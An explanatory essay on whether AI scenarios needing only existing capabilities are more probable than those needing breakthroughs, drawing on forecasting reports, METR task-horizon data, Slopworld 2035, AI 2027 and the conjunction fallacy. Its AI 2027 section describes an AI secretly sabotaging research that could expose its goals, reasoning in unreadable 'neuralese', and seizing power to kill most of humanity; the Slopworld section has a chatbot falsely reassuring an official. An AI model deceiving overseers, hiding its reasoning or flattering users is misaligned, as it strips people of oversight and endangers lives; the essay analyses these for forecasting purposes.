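# Are AI scenarios that need only existing capabilities more plausible than those that need breakthroughs?

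## What counts as an existing capability, and what counts as a breakthrough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) scenarios describe how the technology and its effects might develop over the coming years or decades. Governments, research institutes and companies write them to prepare for the future. Some scenarios describe wider or more harmful use of systems that already exist, such as a wave of automated fraud. Others require an advance that nobody has made yet, such as a machine that learns a job the way a new employee does. Whether scenarios that need less new technology are more plausible depends on what "existing" and "breakthrough" mean, and on whether "more plausible" means more likely.

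### Scenarios, forecasts and likelihood

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, with or without a probability. A forecast gives a date or probability for a particular event and can later be proved right or wrong, so it needs an exact question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no one can cleanly settle whether AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has been reached. The term has several meanings; theirs is roughly a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Prediction websites therefore use narrower tests. These are easier to pass, which probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from expert surveys.

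A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is. If a list of outcomes is complete and no two of them can occur together, their probabilities add up to 1. Sets of scenarios seldom meet these conditions. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures without giving their likelihoods. It describes the real future as likely to contain elements of all five and perhaps to move from one to another. The oil company Shell kept probabilities out of its scenario work in the 1970s and 1980s because planners cannot list every outcome of a future that is still open.

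Planners ask that a scenario be plausible, meaning that its events could credibly happen. This is a weaker claim than saying that they are probable. For example, rolling a six on a die is plausible, but the chance is only one in six. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, a survey of how the field has used the two words, describes how they have long been treated as competing ideas and argues for combining them more freely.

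Ordinary readers may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, ran a simulated planning exercise about either the coronavirus or the housing market in the United Kingdom. They asked some participants for extreme but still "probable" values of outcomes such as the number of deaths, some for extreme but "plausible" values and some for extreme and "surprising" ones. The "probable" and "plausible" answers did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" answers were more extreme. The exercise was not about AI and tested single quantities instead of whole stories, so it is only loose evidence about how people read AI scenarios. Still, a reader who learns that one AI scenario is "more plausible" than another will probably take it to be more likely.

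Which kind of scenario deserves more credence is a question about probability, and the planners' sense of "plausible" gives little basis for ranking them. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judged that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, but they did not assign probabilities to these four outcomes.

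### Three kinds of scenario

An existing-capability scenario is one that requires only abilities AI systems have at a stated date. In one such scenario, criminal groups use the models on sale in December 2026 to break into ten times as many hospitals and small firms as before. The Government Office for Science counts AI-enabled cyberattacks and human dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm without any dramatic gain in capability.

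An extrapolation scenario does need better systems, but they come from continuing known methods with more computing power, data and refinement. Hobbs and colleagues imagine one in which rapid progress continues and AI systems in 2030 carry out many professional computer-based tasks that would take a person a month. These systems still need people to set their general direction and limits.

A scenario depends on a breakthrough if it needs a new method or ability that continuing known methods would not supply. An example is a scenario in which an AI bookkeeper starts out clumsy, learns a client's habits from its own mistakes, and after a year keeps the accounts better than the person who trained it. This requires continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. On evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues found that leading systems largely lacked this ability.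 In their scenario of continued rapid progress, systems still largely lack it in 2030.

Many arguments about AI's future leave out extrapolation and ask only whether a scenario needs a breakthrough. The criminals' campaign needs none, and neither does a machine that does a month's work alone, if known methods keep working. But only the campaign could begin tomorrow. Grouping the two together makes an argument for the campaign seem to support the far more ambitious scenario as well. Leaving out extrapolation can also exclude much of what forecasters expect. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* gives three projections for the next 36 months: a 5 percent chance of a plateau in which most change comes from adopting existing capabilities, a 50 percent chance of steady gains at the present pace, and a 45 percent chance of an accelerated pace with possible discontinuities. Comparing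 only the plateau with the discontinuities would ignore the 50 percent chance of steady gains.

Researchers disagree about where extrapolation ends and breakthrough begins. They have found that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern called a scaling law. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp, in which they include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that expects this process and incremental improvements to lead to AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. A scenario in which AGI arrives in 2031 is therefore an extrapolation for Amodei, but LeCun would say it requires a breakthrough. Both camps expect test scores to rise, so higher scores won't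 settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of tasks.

The trends that forecasters extend already include the effects of past inventions, which further blurs the line between existing capabilities and breakthroughs. Hobbs and colleagues count two recent innovations as transformative: the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their scenario of continued progress allows for more innovations of that size. Extending the trend therefore assumes that inventions will keep arriving at the old rate. An extrapolation scenario in the strict sense extends only existing methods, with more computing power, data and refinement.

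The bookkeeper could also change category. Hobbs and colleagues think developers might gradually approximate continual learning with longer working memories and better note-keeping, which would make a new method unnecessary.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters can also disagree because they are predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues divide the path of an AI ability into three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when widely used products and workflows include the ability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

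In one example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist when it will change society, and fifteen years can pass between the two. To tell whether they disagree, we have to ask whether they would give different dates for the same stage.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes economic deployment as well as capability, but elsewhere in the same report they attribute the 69-year gap to how the survey framed its questions. The figures therefore support the three-stage reading only weakly, though the example of the researcher and the economist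 makes the logical point without them.

In an existing-capability scenario, the capability has already been developed, and only its deployment and effects remain uncertain. An unreleased model in a laboratory exists in RAND's sense, although no hospital or criminal can use it. For most scenarios, the sensible baseline is therefore what publicly available systems can do. Scenarios about the laboratories themselves are an exception, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

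### Not needing a breakthrough and not having one

Saying that an outcome does not need a breakthrough is a claim only about what the outcome requires. It is much bolder to say that no breakthrough will happen, because that is a claim about everything researchers will do in the meantime. The criminals' campaign can go ahead whether the year brings many inventions or none.

In the OECD paper's stalled-progress scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, and no innovation comparable to the transformer or to reasoning models arrives to prevent the plateau. This is a bold claim. Hobbs and colleagues themselves note that, on past trends, some advances in algorithms are likely before 2030, which is evidence against a plateau but not against the scenario involving criminals.

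The appliedAI Institute's figures are easy to misread in the same way. The institute gives a 5 percent chance that capabilities will improve only marginally. That figure is a poor estimate of the chance that existing capabilities will bring large changes, because those changes could just as well come while the systems are improving. The record of predicted breakthroughs is evidence about whether a new one will arrive, and any calculation that compares scenarios has to separate that question from whether the outcome requires one.

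The two claims are not entirely independent, though. A new technique for finding and repairing software flaws could keep the criminals out, so a scenario that needs no breakthrough may still depend on certain breakthroughs not happening. The Government Office for Science has two scenarios with the same low score for capability in 2030, but defences generally keep pace with attacks in one and generally fall behind in the other.

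The bold claim also needs a date, since "no breakthrough by 2030" doesn't rule out one in 2031. In the same office's slowest scenario, developers whose methods have run into limits keep looking for new designs, and institutions used to slow progress may be unprepared if a new design succeeds.

### Why "existing" needs a date

METR, a research group, produces the best-known measure of how fast the baseline of existing capabilities is rising. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results to find the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. A "two-hour horizon" therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by the time people need to do them. It does not mean that the system works alone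 for two hours, or that it can do everything an office worker does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results for successive models up to February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November update.

| Date | Model | Length of software task, in human time |
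|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (release) | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 (release) | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 (release) | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 (METR's update) | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The recent values are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

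Although the measurements are rough, they show that AI systems can reach or exceed a scenario's assumptions within months. In their scenario where progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI systems in 2030 would manage software tasks of about four hours. Their paper came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of METR's range for that model is above four hours. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues extrapolated that AI systems would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration continued. The faster date proved right for the kind of task METR measures, so a scenario that relied on extrapolation in the spring needed only existing capabilities by the winter.

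As of December 2026, public AI systems can complete well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and according to Faisal, that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of the update, adds that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. The systems do worse on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can complete in real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap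 is growing. A scenario that needs a week of well-specified, checkable programming therefore relies on an existing capability, but one that needs a dependable replacement for a research analyst does not yet.

One mathematical ability has already moved from the breakthrough category to the existing one. Hobbs and colleagues record that in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a prestigious competition for pre-university students. Early that year, when reasoning models were only months old, a forecaster could fairly have said that a scenario needing such a system depended on a breakthrough. The same scenario written in December 2026 relies on an ability that has existed for more than a year.

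## What does each kind of scenario assume?

Two detailed scenarios from 2025 show what such stories assume. In *Slopworld 2035*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, mediocre AI ruins institutions because people believe the hype and rely on AI too much ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output). In *AI 2027*, by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. *Slopworld 2035* ends in nuclear war. *AI 2027* has two endings, and its writers thought the one with a biological attack was more likely.

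### Slopworld 2035

The story opens with a company called Vastum, which buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99 percent of its architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. A property developer tells the bot what kind of apartment block he wants and gets back an impressive three-dimensional model. The AI only turns his requests into a list of rooms, windows and materials, and an ordinary computer program then assembles a building from ready-made parts. When a customer becomes frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over from the bot. Nobody considers the site or tells the developer when an idea is bad. The finished building has no boiler room, its basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, and the tenants live with mould.

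The developer still makes a larger profit than usual, because the design was so cheap. Vastum loses money, but investors cover the losses because they hope better AI will make the company profitable later. Only the tenants suffer, and in a housing shortage they have little choice. The AI's mistakes do not harm the people who decide to use it, so the mistakes do not stop its use from spreading.

titotal then extends the pattern to a whole society. In the late 2020s the economy depends on investment in AI, but the promised superintelligence has not arrived. Companies replace experts with inadequate AI because investment would otherwise stop, and they dismiss the experts' objections as attempts to protect jobs. Technology firms control most of the media, and most politicians in both main American parties hold investments in AI, so the opposition is popular but powerless. As experts disappear,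 fewer people remain who can notice errors, repair them or supply good data for training new models. Planes crash and power cuts become common. Eventually, a Vastum employee in charge of military reform connects an AI-built warning system to the nuclear launch system, and the warning system mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles.

Several parts of the Slopworld scenario come from real events. Lawyers filed court documents containing material ChatGPT made up. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that chatbots would replace its staff, and its bot then advised people with eating disorders to lose weight. Workers in India reviewed about 70 percent of the transactions in Amazon shops that the company presented as automated. These cases show that organisations do give AI work it cannot do. They also show people correcting the mistake, since the lawyers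 got into trouble and the charity withdrew its bot. Slopworld assumes that such corrections fail almost everywhere for years.

titotal gives three reasons to think the scenario is more likely than the usual stories of AI doom. First, it needs much less capable AI, which only has to be good enough to fool people. Second, it hardly depends on whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, because an aligned but incompetent system can also get people killed. Third, the problem persists as AI improves, so long as the hype grows faster than the abilities.

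The claim about capabilities holds up best. Hidden workers do much of what Vastum's bot appears to do, so the bot itself needs few abilities that 2025 systems lacked. But titotal concedes that the whole scenario needs better AI than existed when it was written, so in 2025 it was a modest extrapolation scenario. Public systems have since improved so much that, as of December 2026, it probably needs no further technical progress.

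Slopworld requires AI that gives people false confidence, though not hostile AI, so alignment matters more than titotal's argument suggests. Before connecting the warning system, Vastum asks a chatbot ten times whether this is a good idea, and the chatbot reassures him each time. A model that reported its limits honestly could have stopped the chain of events there, and training models to do that is part of alignment work.

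People could keep relying too much on AI as it improves, but this particular story would not work with much better AI, because a more capable bot would remember the boiler room. In the story, progress is slow or absent wherever good training data is scarce, and titotal adds that the danger lasts only if real superintelligence does not arrive soon. The scenario therefore needs no breakthrough, but it assumes that certain breakthroughs will not happen. Part of the evidence for slow progress was soon out of date. The essay cited language models' poor results on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, but later that year AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

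Despite these advantages, titotal considers Slopworld very unlikely. The public already distrusts technology companies, and a backlash would probably bring in laws against the worst uses long before society fell apart. Only an extreme shift of power towards a few very rich people could prevent those laws. titotal believes such a shift is under way but doubts it is strong enough.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. Each model helps to build the next. The scenario measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast the company improves its algorithms with how fast its researchers would improve them without AI. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes three weeks' progress in one week. The final figure below comes from *When Decades Become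 Days*, an analysis of the scenario.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
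| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Does every cognitive task much better than the best human | 2,500 |

Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2, intensifying an arms race already under way. Agent-4 develops goals of its own and secretly sabotages research that might expose them. OpenBrain's safety team finds suggestive evidence of this, a whistleblower leaks it, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues. Agent-5 gains the trust of government and business, oversees a robot economy, and in 2030 kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, and humans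 stay in control.

The title refers to the year the writers thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates, with even chances of an earlier or later arrival, were somewhat later.

*When Decades Become Days* offers one way to reach the final multiplier, by combining four gains that would each be remarkable. AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid the bugs that would have ruined half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500).

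The process also has to start without much help from AI. If a system automated 80 percent of an engineer's work, the remaining 20 percent would still take as long as before, so output could rise at most fivefold. The effect on progress would be even smaller because research also depends on chips and data. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) described engineers and researchers delegating more and more of their work to AI. The process would begin this way, but we can't infer from the amount of work delegated how much faster the research goes.

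The scenario also assumes that the AI learns almost everything inside the laboratory. Agent-5, for example, has to become superhuman at business strategy with little chance to run a business. *When Decades Become Days* contrasts this with the experience of Waymo, whose driverless cars began honking at one another at night in a crowded San Francisco car park. Its developers had evidently not foreseen the problem, and discovered it only because they had put many cars on real streets.

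However, the scenario needs language models to make steady progress only in the abilities that drive AI research, and their other abilities can catch up later. A contributor to *Do confident short timelines make sense?* found this the scenario's most persuasive point. It makes the early steps less demanding, but the other abilities still have to catch up within months.

### What AI 2027 extrapolates and what AI has to invent

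In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, divides the argument into two steps: AI fully automates coding by 2026 or early 2027, and AGI follows within months or a year.

The coding step relies on METR's time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. They wrote that if the trend continued to speed up, AI could reach 80 percent reliability by March 2027 on tasks that take a skilled person years.

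The predicted date depends heavily on how much the trend speeds up. Suppose that one doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so no task would be too long after a little over three years. If each doubling takes 99 percent as long, the total is 400 months, or about 33 years. Lifland's model counts computing power and better algorithms instead of months, but small changes in this factor move its dates in the same way.

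Lifland expects the curve to bend upwards because an AI that beats people at every task must also beat them at very long ones, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite. Going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. But these arguments don't establish when the curve will bend, and Lifland calls its shape one of the forecast's two biggest limitations. The other is that nobody knows what time horizon full automation of coding requires. The first step therefore uses known methods, but it assumes more than a continuation of the past trend.

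The scenario introduces new methods in March 2027, when thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One is "neuralese", a way for a model to think without words. An ordinary language model reasons by writing text and reading it back. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). With neuralese, the model passes thousands of internal numbers back to itself, which may carry over 1,000 times as much information.

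The other is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model use extra computing power to find better answers, trains a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeats the process.

Neither idea was new in 2025. Researchers at Meta had published a version of neuralese in 2024, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo had learned through a similar cycle of search and imitation. The obstacles to using them were practical. Neuralese makes training less efficient, because the model can no longer learn to predict many tokens at once. Distillation worked mainly in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Both advances therefore lie near the boundary between extrapolation and breakthrough.

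The later breakthroughs in AI 2027 are larger than the early ones. Agent-4 learns far more efficiently than earlier systems, and Agent-5's design is "arguably a completely new paradigm". AI does most of the inventing in both cases. The scenario needs breakthroughs, but people only have to build an AI that is good enough at research to make the larger ones itself.

Some of these breakthroughs affect how dangerous the scenario is more than how fast it moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first automated researchers still reason in readable English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the scenario becomes more optimistic.

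In early 2026, Lifland's median date for a fully automated coder was 2032, and for AGI about 2035. Kokotajlo's medians were 2029 and 2030, and he gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20 percent chance that it would take more than about ten. In the scenario, it takes nine months. Some earlier changes to the forecast came after critics, including titotal, pointed out faults in the timeline model and Lifland accepted them.

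### Does general AI need new methods?

AI 2027 assumes that methods close to today's can produce an automated researcher. The wider question is whether models will keep improving as developers add computing power and data and, if they do, whether the improvements will add up to general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues call this the capability crux, where a crux is a question whose answer would change people's forecasts.

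RAND's report describes three positions. Scaling maximalists, including Amodei, expect larger versions of today's systems to be enough for AGI by the early 2030s, with AI helping in the research. Paradigm-shift advocates accept deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a foundation but think it needs major additions. Some of them expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while others, who expect a more radical change, say the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but think obstacles to deployment will delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*.

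AI 2027 only partly fits the label "scaling maximalism", though Sarma and colleagues treat it as the most detailed statement of that view. They say maximalists regard better algorithms as incidental compared with more computing power. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms, including new paradigms.

The evidence in RAND's report does not settle whether breakthroughs are needed. Scaling laws have held as computing power grew by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting models perform competently in fields as different as coding and medicine. But they fail on some unfamiliar problems, and developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, might make up for the shortage.

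Yann LeCun makes one of the most detailed arguments for a new paradigm. Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each based on those before it. LeCun argues that such systems lack an internal model of the world, cannot plan, and have no contact with the world through senses. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Such a system might learn that balls fall by watching them roll off tables, without having to put the scene into words.

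Scott Alexander, a co-writer of AI 2027, replies to such critics in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and asks which common ancestor AGI and today's language models would share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the human brain does, and will probably use deep learning. If so, developers could still use much of what they have under a new paradigm, including their chips and much of their experience training large networks.

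LeCun also allows for an early breakthrough. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. He and Alexander can agree that AGI might come in the 2030s even if they disagree about language models.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, AI 2027 could still happen. Agent-3 only has to be good enough at AI research to help find whatever design is missing, even if it is not generally intelligent in his sense. A stronger objection, which Sarma and colleagues also report, is that current systems cannot reliably make the conceptual leaps that new designs require, so people will have to make them. If that is true, OpenBrain's progress slows to the pace of its human researchers, and the scenario fails in the spring or summer of 2027.

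The two sides did not move closer to agreement in 2026. In January, Dario Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. LeCun has left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes other researchers who are backing alternatives to scaling. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads another company, saying the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutskever's view lies between the two sides, because he thinks large computers still matter but researchers need new ideas to run on them.

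### Technical and social conditions compared

The table sets out what each scenario needs in order to reach its catastrophe.

| Condition | Slopworld 2035 | AI 2027, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | Good enough to fool customers and officials | Far above the best humans at every cognitive task |
| New methods | None | Several, most of them found largely by AI |
| Pace of progress | Slow enough that AI stays worse than the experts it replaces | Fast enough that each system soon builds a better one |
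| AI's goals | No hostile goals, but false reassurance | Goals that conflict with people's and survive attempts to correct them |
| Money | Investors and public contracts cover losses for years | Investors pay for enormous data centres |
| Experts | Lose their jobs and their influence | Give warnings that fail to stop the work |
| Government | Serves the technology companies | Supports the leading company for fear of China |
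| Public opposition | Fails for years | Fails for a few months, until AI is too powerful to stop |
| Last step | Officials let a faulty system control nuclear weapons | Officials let AI run much of the economy and the armed forces |

Slopworld makes fewer technical assumptions than AI 2027, but AI 2027 makes many social assumptions too. Its race ending requires public, congressional and foreign opposition to fail. In July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. After the leak in October, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause.

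In AI 2027, opposition has to fail only briefly, because OpenBrain keeps its best models secret and the public first hears of Agent-4 in October, two months before superintelligence. Slopworld's opponents can see the bad buildings and hear about the plane crashes, but they have to keep losing for years.

The two stories also differ in how companies or machines gain political power. In AI 2027, much of that power comes from the AI's abilities. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and by 2030 AI has captured government and the media. No AI in Slopworld is clever enough to do this, so people have to capture these institutions first. If voters and courts keep their power, titotal's argument implies that they would stop the collapse.

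Slow adoption is also a bigger problem for Slopworld than for the first half of AI 2027. OpenBrain can automate its own research while hospitals, schools and architects carry on as before. Slopworld requires those institutions to hand over their work quickly, which economic sceptics doubt they would do. It assumes less engineering progress than AI 2027, but it also assumes that institutions change faster and correct their mistakes less often.

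Scenarios in which over-reliance on AI causes smaller harms assume much less. A single firm can put up a bad building, or a single army can trust a bad target list, without any change in who runs the country.

### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

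Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

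If the officials' account is right, an existing system contributed to a massacre without any new ability or hostile goal. But outdated intelligence can lead to a missile strike on the wrong building even without AI. To judge Maven's part, investigators would have to establish whether analysts would have chosen the same target without it. Speed may also have mattered, because a thousand targets in a day is more than 40 an hour, which could leave little time to check whether a building had become a school.

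The case resembles the part of Slopworld in which an institution trusts its AI and ignores people who know better, but it does not show that the institution will keep doing so. American officials told reporters what they thought had gone wrong, and newspapers published it, whereas in titotal's story the technology companies control most of the press.

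## Does needing fewer technical conditions make a scenario more probable?

titotal's claim that Slopworld is likelier because it needs less capable AI resembles a theorem of probability, that adding a condition to a story can never make the story more likely. The theorem is true, but it only compares a story with a longer version of itself. Slopworld and AI 2027 are different stories, and ranking them takes some idea of how likely their conditions are.

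### The conjunction rule

The theorem is known as the conjunction rule. If A and B are any two events, the probability that both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens. To prove it, note that whenever A happens, B either happens too or does not. These two cases cannot occur together, so their probabilities add up:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

A probability cannot be negative, so the last term is zero or more, and P(A) is at least as large as P(A and B).

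Suppose a hospital starts using an AI receptionist in 30 out of 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of those 30, it also dismisses its human receptionists. Those 20 futures are part of the 30, so adding the dismissals to the scenario cannot make it more likely.

The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other. But their connection affects how much an extra condition lowers the probability, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. In the hospital's case, P(B|A) is 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds. If the extra condition had been that the AI receptionist uses electricity, P(B|A) would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed the same. A long list of conditions therefore makes a scenario only slightly less probable if most of them follow from the others.

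### The forecasters in Istanbul

An extra condition can't make a scenario more probable, but people often judge that it does when it makes the story more coherent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

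The table gives the average estimates from this test and two similar ones. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages.

| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30 percent fall in American oil consumption (cause: dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
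| Students | Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America (cause: earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

An invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break for any reason, but the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations seems quite likely if Soviet troops invade Poland, and this raises the estimate for both events together, although the invasion itself was improbable.

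Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities can be "highly misleading". Besides the errors above, people can easily picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps but struggle to picture all the unlikely ways it could fail. AI 2027 follows one company's plan month by month. A power shortage, a lawsuit or a ruined training run could each delay that plan, though a story about such a delay would be less engaging.

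### Details as burdens

In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, applied these results to predictions about technology. He warns that a vivid forecast often combines several claims, and that people treat evidence for one of them as evidence for all of them. In one of his examples, a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an international control agreement. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that it will be China. He recommends asking what evidence supports each detail separately.

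AI 2027 has many such details. In the scenario, for example, China steals Agent-2 early in 2027. The claim that AI could take over AI research doesn't depend on that theft, so finding the claim convincing is no reason to expect the theft.

Yudkowsky also suggests measuring each claim's improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a probability of 1/2 has one bit and one with a probability of 1/16 has four, so together they have five bits, or a probability of 1/32. People tend to average the claims instead, which lets a plausible detail make up for an implausible one. Adding the bits works only if the later claim's bits are based on its probability given that the earlier claim is true. If the later claim is always true when the earlier one is, it adds no bits.

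Yudkowsky thinks the forecasters in Istanbul should have cut their estimates by at least a factor of four when they saw the word "and". A fourfold cut would have lowered their estimate from 0.47 percent to about 0.12 percent, just below the other group's 0.14 percent. But this factor fits one experiment and isn't a general rule for added details. The right reduction depends on how many of the ways relations could have broken off involved an invasion of Poland. If nearly all of them did, the reduction should have been slight.

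### When a detail adds information

The forecasters have a partial defence. Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions of the question, so no one gave contradictory answers. The longer version also mentioned a way relations could collapse. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland might reasonably have answered 0.14 percent to the shorter version and then 0.47 percent to the longer one. To be consistent, that forecaster would then have had to raise the estimate for a break from any cause to at least 0.47 percent.

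Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other findings fit this defence. Naming a motive or cause tended to raise people's estimates when it explained the event well, was fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind at once, so a forecaster could easily have overlooked it. The effect was smaller for a large fall in oil consumption, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who hear of such a fall think of high prices anyway.

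But overlooked causes cannot explain everything. In another test, 115 students read about a Mr F., whom researchers had picked at random from a health survey, and chose the more probable of two statements shown side by side. One was that Mr F. had had at least one heart attack, and the other that he had had at least one and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the longer statement. When that statement gave the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, the share of errors fell to 29 percent. The link between age and heart attacks had apparently misled many of the students.

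Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up its own development could reasonably assign a higher probability to AGI by 2030 after reading AI 2027. That probability has to cover every route to AGI, including routes that don't involve stolen models or neuralese. A reader who thinks the scenario is more likely than AGI by 2030 has made the students' mistake.

### Comparing two different stories

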